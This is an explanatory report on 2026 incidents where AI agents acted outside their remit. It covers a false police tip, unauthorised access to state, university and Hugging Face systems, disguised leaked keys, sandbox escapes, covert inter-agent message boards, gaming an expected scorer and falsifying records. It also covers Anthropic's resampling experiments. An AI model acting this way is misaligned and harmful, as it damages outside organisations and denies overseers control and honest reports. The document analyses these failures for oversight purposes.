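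Late on 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide, which included a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", and mentioned the street named on the page. The page gave no description of a perpetrator. The model asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form.

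Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers then searched the website's records and found that the tip had been marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

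The tip was a near miss only because it was stopped by a spam filter that had nothing to do with AI safety. If it had reached a detective, it might have wasted some hours on a nonexistent witness or given a family false hope, but one vague anonymous tip would probably not have done much more than that. An agent sending thousands of them could make a police tip line useless, and if it took 72 days to detect, it would have had plenty of time to do so.

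Anthropic attributes most of the disclosed behaviour to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. This doesn't fit the police tip, because nothing was blocking the model when it made up a tip for the form. Anthropic's separate explanation for this case is more convincing. It believes that Claude was only producing sample content for the exercise and was not trying to mislead anyone.

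Whether the model broke a rule depends on whether a false statement to the police counts as "destructive". Most people would say it does, which makes this a scope error. The test's designers share the blame because they told the model to perform invented tasks on randomly chosen live pages, and real people were bound to read what it submitted to some of them.

*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that an agent submitted a form to a federal agency after being explicitly told not to. Fortune similarly describes a separate incident in which the model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. The federal form is the clearest scope error in the disclosure because the agent's written instructions prohibited the exact action it took. Anthropic did not name the agency, and the only public indication of the damage is the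 company's assessment that the known cases had "minimal real-world impact."

In the state case, an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5, a much more capable model than Haiku, for a statistics project. The relevant data was in a database that a state agency charged to access. According to Bot Mutiny, the model obtained an access token, a kind of digital key, from the agency's public dashboard and used it to query the database without paying. The same model found working tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and sent requests directly to the server behind the map.

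An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, went further. When it could not reach a scientific tool it needed on a university's website, it exploited a weakness in a script on the university's server to run its own commands there. The financial loss in all three cases seems to have been small, but the university case counts as an incident even if nothing broke, because running commands on a stranger's server without permission is unauthorised access.

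These were scope errors too, and they fit Anthropic's account of persistence well. The agents sought the statistics, map data and scientific analysis their tasks called for, but used methods that neither the operator nor the website's owner had approved. Zhang argued that persistence is the precursor to cheating on impossible tasks. His argument also applies to these tasks, which were only blocked or expensive, since the researcher, for example, could have paid the fee.

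Nearly everything known about these cases comes from Anthropic, which found them, investigated them and decided how much to publish. The company says its view of them may change with further analysis. It has also built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests, but engineers who already know the cases can be expected to block them, so the result shows little about whether the tools would stop new kinds of incident. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight organisation Transluce, who welcomed the disclosure and said it underscored the need for independent verification.

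### OpenAI's 53 image uploads

*Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has disclosed 53 cases in which its agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. The agents could do harm with access that users had good reason to give them, since an agent must be able to open a picture to edit or describe it. The harm depends on what the images showed and who could see them afterwards. Deleting an upload removes that copy, but not any that other people or automated systems have already made.

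It is unclear how to classify these cases from their number alone, without the users' requests and the agents' reasoning. An agent might upload a picture because the next tool it needs accepts only a web address. That would be a scope error, because the upload crosses a limit the user never thought to state. The agent might also misunderstand a request to share something. A goal error seems less likely, because it is hard to see how uploading a picture would raise an agent's score or serve some other substitute for the task.

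Another OpenAI case was a scope error. Mawson describes an agent that was trying to obtain another team's work and published a secret access key on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. The agent disguised the key so that security controls would not catch it. Anyone who found the key could have used it until its owners cancelled it. Whatever was going on inside the model, the disguise is hard to explain as carelessness, because the agent's actions took the controls into account and went around them.

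### Whether these were ordinary software faults

Amazon's defence of Kiro could apply to several of these cases. Faulty scripts erased databases long before AI agents did, and engineers with too much access have taken down large services with one mistaken command. The remedies also predate agents: separating the live system from the test copy, granting only the access a job needs, having a second person check, and keeping backups. Calling an agent rogue can do harm if it excuses the people around it. Cross warns that the debate may shift accountability away from those who chose the model, designed the workflow and granted the access.

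This is largely right for the Replit and Kiro cases, since tighter permissions would have stopped both deletions. Both companies tightened theirs afterwards. The cases also show why a written rule in a prompt, such as Lemkin's code freeze, is a poor substitute for a permission. George Spafford, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Mawson, "Written corporate policies cannot physically stop an agent from making a destructive error."

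However, many organisations lack the ordinary remedies. Cross cites a Salt Security survey in which 17.5 percent of organisations could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly in a live system, and 12.5 percent could consistently trace everything an agent had done. Salt Security sells protection against such problems, so it benefits from low figures, but even if the true shares were twice as high, most organisations would still rely on somebody to notice when an agent misbehaved.

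The objection also assumes that a permission is equally safe whoever holds it. A company lets an engineer delete a live system because it trusts the engineer almost never to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers handle 10,000 routine bugs a year and wrongly choose deletion once in 100,000 jobs, while agents choose it once in 1,000. With identical permissions, the expected number of outages is

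10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 a year with engineers, and 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 a year with agents.

Amazon is right that a person could have caused the same outage. Knowing whether a person was as likely to cause it would require the actual rates at which people and AI agents cause such outages, and Amazon's reply did not include them.

A script does only what its text specifies, and an engineer can read it before running it. But an agent works out its commands as it goes, so nobody can review them beforehand unless it stops to ask. Bollinger and colleagues argue that in the AWS case the system was working as designed, so there was no faulty line of code in Kiro for an engineer to fix.

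An agent's good performance can also lead people to give it excessive permissions. Experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed described how oversight weakens as agents prove useful: people review the output less critically, lose track of what the agent has done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give away. An auditor investigating an accident could correctly conclude that somebody had granted too much access, but they may have done so because the agent had worked well for months.

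Permissions explain much less of the harm to outsiders. Anyone may publish a blog post, and police tip lines are meant to accept anonymous messages, so no access control failed in the matplotlib or Philadelphia cases. An operator can bar an agent from posting or submitting anything, and Anthropic has cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet for now. But an agent needs to submit forms to renew a licence or book a hotel for a customer.

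The state and university cases involved ordinary software faults, but in other people's systems. The operator could not have repaired them, and the agencies could not have known that a statistics project at an AI company would lead an agent to look for those faults. Website owners have always had to expect intruders, and now they also have to expect agents that come for a legitimate reason and break in when something blocks them.

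Lynch and colleagues distinguish an agent that makes an ordinary mistake from one that recognises it is acting against its operator and continues through an unauthorised channel. The term "software fault" obscures this difference. They argue that a model that misses the harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the problem and goes ahead.

In one simulation, an office agent running on GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a fictional founder who is closing a company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In one run, the agent sent the investors the founder's misleading figure and later removed the payment from the records at the founder's request. In another, it found evidence of the deception, passed it to a lawyer, and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. The job required access to the files and the investors' addresses, and the agent used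 that access both to help the fraud and to expose it, so permissions could not have allowed one and blocked the other. Many people would approve of the warning, but the agent overruled its user based on its own reading of some files, which it could have misread.

In another simulation, the agent objected to an AI experiment, but its team approved it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Of the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one of 20 runs, though most sometimes intervened without permission and told the team. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would bring out such behaviour and tuned this one partly on Gemini, so the rates don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary work. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output also expressed suspicion that it was in a test.

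Of the real cases, the disguised key and the federal form provide the strongest evidence that an agent knowingly overrode a restriction. In each, the agent either worked around a control or did something its instructions had ruled out. The form may still have been a lapse, since a model can lose track of an instruction during a long task. An ordinary mistake is enough to explain everything publicly known about the police tip and the AWS outage.

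## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the break-in.

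The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, sealed-off computers without direct internet access, and turned off some safeguards to find out the most the models could do. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use with the safeguards on.

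The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

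### First signs in training

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a way to do it and tried to break through one of the few tools it could reach, an internal package store called Artifactory, from which agents installed software. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file in the store.

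On 12 May, another agent lacked a file from a protein database. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have it, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents had found such notes and were writing their own. OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for the store, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

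By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, drawing partly on what they had read in one another's notes. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not describe any response, and agents kept using the board through June.

Also on 26 May, agents in another run used login keys they had found online to write data to Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July break-in. Still, its agents were using other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission more than six weeks before the attack.

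### The alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to the agents, which were using the store to post messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

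OpenAI does not explain that advice. One likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alarm about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working. But the responders already knew that agents in separate sandboxes were communicating and that the agents were moving through a network that was not their target.

The agents then overloaded the store, which went down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an account the agents had created and evidence that the agents had administrator control of the service. OpenAI took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July, with the known flaws blocked. It also told the store's developer about the vulnerability. Testing resumed on 7 July.

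The leaders responsible for incident response could have kept the tests shut down, but according to OpenAI, they did not yet know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. One team had already seen the board in May, and the responders of 27 June had also identified it.

So the leaders treated the problem as a security hole and closed it, which did not make the agents less willing to look for another. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest new runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had started. By that afternoon they also had a new message board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff did not detect this second breakout.

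The agents adapted to the repair as an adversarial system would in Gruetzemacher's scheme, although what they wanted was to pass a test.

### The break-in

Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked for help in a part of the store that became the main message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had used it and sent over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

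On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face login keys in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal files, including credentials for the company's live systems. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. About 700 agents joined the attack, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

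The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They took credentials for cloud accounts, the company's private network and its internal messaging. They also changed a private repository, but the change never reached a product. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports two other victims, a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user of a service that OpenAI has not named.

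The attack had already slowed when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the most important coordinators. Nobody has explained why, but the investigators think some outside process probably ended the runs, in which case luck helped limit the damage.

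On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered what its agents had done because they were also attacking its own systems. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity around the package store. Agents running on a different unreleased model had found keys and code that earlier agents had left there, and had used them to regain administrator access. About two hours and forty minutes after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. These included credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

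On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI recognised its role nine days after the intrusion began and announced it on 21 July. It says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

### How much warning OpenAI had

The table counts the days from each sign that staff noticed to 11 July, when the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

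| Date | What staff noticed | What they did | Days before 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet | No known response | About 46 |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity by ExploitGym agents | Let the run continue | 14 |
| 5 July | Agents in control of the package store | Rebuilt the store and resumed tests on 7 July | 6 |

By this count the lead time was about 46 days. The attempt of 8 May came 64 days before the intrusion, but OpenAI's report doesn't mention anyone noticing it at the time. If the agents' takeover of the package store on 26 June already counts as a harm, the lead time falls to 31 days and the alert of 27 June came a day late.

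Acting on a warning sign might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI could have stopped the run on 27 June and still started the July runs if nobody had asked why the agents were working together. The May sign mattered more because OpenAI was still training its research models then. OpenAI says the agents that set up the July board had been trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. If both helped agents finish tasks, training would have rewarded their use, so leaving them open may have helped to create the behaviour that OpenAI later failed to stop.

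OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' chains of thought. It says the present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably true, though OpenAI built the expanded system knowing what had happened. The company also had much more warning than that at the time. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a tool raised an alert and responders correctly identified the source.

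A new rule for responding to alarms may therefore matter more than the monitoring. OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The alert of 27 June was real, so the rule would have required staff to stop the run.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, messages between agents and training that had rewarded cheating.

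No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These are 22 percent of the test, but they made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks therefore came up about 47 times as often as the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, although ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. Time may also explain part of the gap, because agents work longer on hopeless tasks, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow.

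This fits Zhang's account of persistence. The ExploitGym agents also seem to have had no obvious way to flag a task and quit. Having that option reduced GPT-5's cheating in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. One of the ExploitGym agents considered reporting the breach and noted that there was no user to tell.

The messages grew out of a skill that OpenAI deliberately teaches its models, which is sharing work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channel when the tool was switched off, and training reinforced the habit. Over one of the main model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data that agents should have kept separate, rose sharply.

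OpenAI also found that its training had directly rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and also earned a reward. Such tampering became more common over the same period of training.

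That evidence is suggestive, but it shows only that the behaviour increased while training rewarded it. OpenAI reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without those rewards, so nobody can say how much of the July behaviour each cause explains.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, used to be a safety engineer at OpenAI. She thinks this explanation misplaces the blame, arguing that OpenAI neglected "very basic engineering practices" and that talk of models with their own intentions lets the company avoid responsibility while advertising how powerful its products are. Much of the record supports her criticism of the engineering. OpenAI gave its agents a shared credential for a service with a path to the internet, and resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over that service. It could have removed the service from the research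 environment and blocked outgoing connections before the break-in, but did so only afterwards.

Khlaaf goes too far in saying that such practices could have "perfectly prevented" the incident, since the agents found several previously unknown flaws. Full isolation would probably have contained them, but it would have hindered tests that need outside software. Better engineering also would not have changed what the agents were inclined to try. OpenAI is responsible both for the weak barriers and for training the model to try to get past them.

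### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right flag for any task without doing the task. The agents therefore hardly needed to steal the answers, though the attack had at first looked like an attempt to do so.

The agents held back the flags because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would review their actions and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have gotten perfect scores by handing in the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and broke into Hugging Face partly to look for clues about how it worked.

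The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents from the hour when the most joined the attack. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 it was the main reason to join. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. The split is rough because the investigators had no time to check the labels closely and the two motives overlap. But messages on the board support this result, since by 10 July most were already about making a cheat look legitimate.

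The attack was a scope error because Hugging Face was never a permitted target. It was also a goal error because the agents prioritized a passing score over the hacking skill that the score was supposed to measure.

The agents also knew the attack was outside the intended scope. One acknowledged this, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is better evidence than the Replit agent's account of its own panic, because this agent wrote it before acting and without being asked for an explanation. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in.

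A few agents showed some restraint. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were much more willing to trespass than to cause some kinds of damage.

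No agent alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it in about 1,300 transcripts. Agents tried to falsify the records of their actions and succeeded in at least 7 percent of the transcripts, always in small tests that were easy to spot. Their reasoning was nearly always about the automated scorer or security software, and rarely about people. This is mildly reassuring, but a skilful forgery would be harder to find, and the investigators could not rule one out.

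The case also bears on Hubinger's prediction that copies of one model would find it easy to coordinate. Nearly all the attackers were copies, and they cooperated. Some even ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. But OpenAI had trained these models to work together, so their similarity may not explain the cooperation. They also interfered with each other, and one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody had wanted.

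The OpenAI agents gave weeks of warning, and even crashed the service they were using, whereas Hubinger expected coordinated copies to give no warning. But the agents were trying to pass a test, so they had little reason to hide from OpenAI's staff. A group planning to seize power would have had much more reason to hide.

### The hundredfold drop

OpenAI's products have protections that the ExploitGym agents lacked, including standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from OpenAI's products could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. In a separate trial, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tried it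 on.

A large drop is plausible, given how much the choice of product mattered in Qu and colleagues' trials. But OpenAI published the ratio without the two rates behind it, and a hundredth of a high rate can still be too much. If the same drop had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, then

700 agents ÷ 100 = 7 agents

would have taken part. A single agent found both the login keys and the first way in, so seven might have been enough to start a break-in, though they would have had much less help in extending it.

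The report is also unclear about which systems the figure describes. One passage attributes the drop to ChatGPT's set-up and another to that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The research model behind most of the attack may not have been part of the test, because OpenAI built the test after the incident and had stopped running that model by 25 July.

Even a precise figure for the products would be weak evidence about the setting where the incident happened. Developers turn protections off in tests like ExploitGym to measure what a model can do without them, and they run such tests on new models before anyone knows how those models behave. For that setting, OpenAI plans to rely on stronger isolation and monitoring.

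### The terms of the outside investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, so they could not examine the signs in May or the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. Their terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and how the behaviour arose in training.

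METR had earlier listed questions a proper investigation should answer. According to The Decoder, these included which models were involved, under what conditions, and what safeguards were active. The agreement with OpenAI covered the models and much of their behaviour, but not whether the safeguards worked or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.

As a result, the investigators did not check the sequence of missed warning signs, which is much of why the case matters. The account of those signs comes from OpenAI's own report, which advisers it hired, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped to validate. OpenAI had little reason to invent evidence against itself, so the signs it lists are probably real, but it may have left others out.

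The investigators also could not run the main model. OpenAI had cut off access to it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had written, but they could not test whether the same model would still have attacked if it had been given solvable tasks or a way to report a problem.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5 percent of the attacking agents had run on that same model. Wijk and colleagues say GPT-5.6 Sol made errors, often adopted the agents' point of view, and could have misled them without their noticing.

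On their second visit, the investigators had transcripts for only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. On the third they had over 90 percent, and only then did they discover that agents had falsified records. To check the larger set, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and traced 99 of them to an agent in their data. Their account of those few days in July is therefore fairly reliable. The two-day investigation originally planned would have missed an important part of it.

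OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators say they have marked every cut that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their findings, but admit that some of their judgement calls reflected a worry that other companies might stop inviting outsiders in.

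Khlaaf, through the AI Now Institute, rejects trade secrets as a justification for such limits, because outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. The comparison is fair on secrecy, but OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood Research, and they had no power to demand anything. OpenAI allowed more than it had to, but it also decided what the investigation would cover and could still present the result as independent.

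A second case soon showed that a fixed window can miss agent activity. In late August, the researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the web for traces of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, where agents had been sharing ways to cheat on tasks and get round restrictions. The activity dated from May. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes the agents as working on a test of web research.

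*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks but confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report about it. The two cases may well have been separate, but if agents in another environment had the same idea in the same month, OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face attack as the product of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" is harder to accept.

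In the Hugging Face case, automated monitoring raised the alarm on 27 June, but the staff who answered it let the run continue. The alarm counts against the claim in TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* that OpenAI and Anthropic have never found a breakout by automated detection, though the claim holds for the wiki. The article also reports that fifteen state attorneys general have ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the Hugging Face case.

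## Anthropic's four incidents: test exercises that reached real companies

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its test records for similar incidents. It found four, going back to January 2026, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security exercises. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through a flaw they found, whereas the Claude models used a connection left open by a configuration mistake.

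All four exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, a common form of hacking practice. The model receives a fictional scenario and a target machine, and has to break in and retrieve secret text called the flag. Irregular, a security company that builds tests for AI developers, supplied the environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was untrue because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompts also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag.

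As in the OpenAI case, the models ran without the safeguards that released products have to block hacking, though they kept their ordinary safety training. In each run, one copy of Claude worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

### What the four models did

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of one user of a made-up company's chat application. It spent about 1,800 actions attacking the right target without success, then widened its search and found a real company with almost the same name. It wrote in its chain of thought that the website was real and attacked it anyway. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account, and it stopped only when it lost access. Four runs of this exercise ended in attacks on the same company. In July, Anthropic considered this the incident with the most serious impact.

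Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, found that someone at its fictional target regularly installed a certain software package. It planned to publish a harmful version on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and wait for the target to install it. Anthropic thinks the exercise's designers may have intended this solution, but Mythos 5 had reached the real PyPI. Opening an account required an email address, and the model took hundreds of actions trying to get one. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

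Mythos 5 published the package after about 1,400 actions, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of them leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target partway through the exercise because the environment shut the target machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and used about 50,000 tokens testing whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It then assumed that neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets, broke into one, downloaded files and left a remote-control script behind. It eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared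 the company out of scope and stopped.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and recognised that the task had become impossible. It used the command for giving up, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it got into an outside organisation's machine that it took to be part of the exercise, gained administrator rights and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model ran out of tokens.

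All four incidents were scope errors of the kind Yang and colleagues studied, in which nobody had stated the limit. The Claude models were still looking for the flag they had been asked to find, so these were not also goal errors, as the attack on Hugging Face was. In three of the four, the model had also run out of legitimate ways to finish. That again fits Zhang's account of persistence, although Opus 4.6 persisted partly because it could not quit.

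### The searches

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and found three of the incidents the next day. It contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. At first it reached only two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. Someone who read the transcripts of a thousand randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding at least one of the six.

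Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on AI agents to search the records, and the agents missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, an outside investigator. The set included the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. It could still have missed a case that left none of the expected signs or that Claude misjudged. It also did not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic disclosed the false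 police tip and the university intrusion a month later.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." The harness is the software around the model. In an alignment failure, the model itself tends to act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic reasoned that its prompts had told the models they were in a simulation and the models had believed this, "arguably reasonably." It was cautiously encouraged that the most recent of the three models had stopped by itself.

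Anthropic had changed its position by the end of August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described two alignment failures but left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real. Anthropic also blamed the set-up, because the prompt contained a false statement about the internet and one fictional target shared its name with a real website.

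Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, went further. It found biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could lead to harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have based strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said it believed. The same caution applies to the Replit agent's account of its own panic.

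Anthropic changed its view only in part. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed, and it had seen milder forms of both failings before. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. But its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Some of the strongest evidence of bias comes from comparing Mythos 5's judgments during the incident with those of separate copies of the model. Anthropic showed the copies the results of Mythos 5's actions one at a time, without the rest of the run, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated about 1 percent as signs of the real internet. It had described 72 percent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the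 other 27 percent.

Part of this gap is reasonable, because the operator had told the original model that it had no internet access and the separate copies had not read that statement. But a statement like that should lose its force as contrary evidence builds up. Suppose that the prompt justified odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and that each result was twice as likely to come from a real system. These numbers are invented. After ten results, the odds would be

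1,000 ÷ 2¹⁰ = 1,000 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 1,

which is about even. The results in a real run are not independent of one another, so more than ten might be needed, but Mythos 5 saw hundreds. It also counted evidence of reality as evidence of a good simulation. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Just after the model decided to publish the package, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that it might be. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though evidence of the danger had been accumulating.

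Its answers also varied with their apparent audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of ordinary answers and in 27 percent of those the researchers described as private notes. When it conceded some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming complete certainty in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent.

### The resampling experiments

A model's stated beliefs may have little to do with what makes it act. To test this, Anthropic's researchers cut off the record of a run shortly before a decision, changed something the model had seen, and let it continue from there. They repeated this many times and compared how often the model continued the attack with and without the change. If the model attacks because it believes the target is simulated, evidence that the target is real should make it attack less often.

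The table gives the main results. For Mythos 5, "carried on" means acting outside the sandbox or failing to stop. For Opus 4.7, it means any contact with the real company's system, and for the internal model, it means failing to back off within ten actions.

| Model | What the researchers added | Carried on without it | Carried on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | about 45% | about 45% |
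| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before the model acted | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
| Internal model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | 94.5% | 0% |

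In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the added signs raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it was just as likely to go ahead. In one replay it noted that the store looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and wrote "proceeding regardless".

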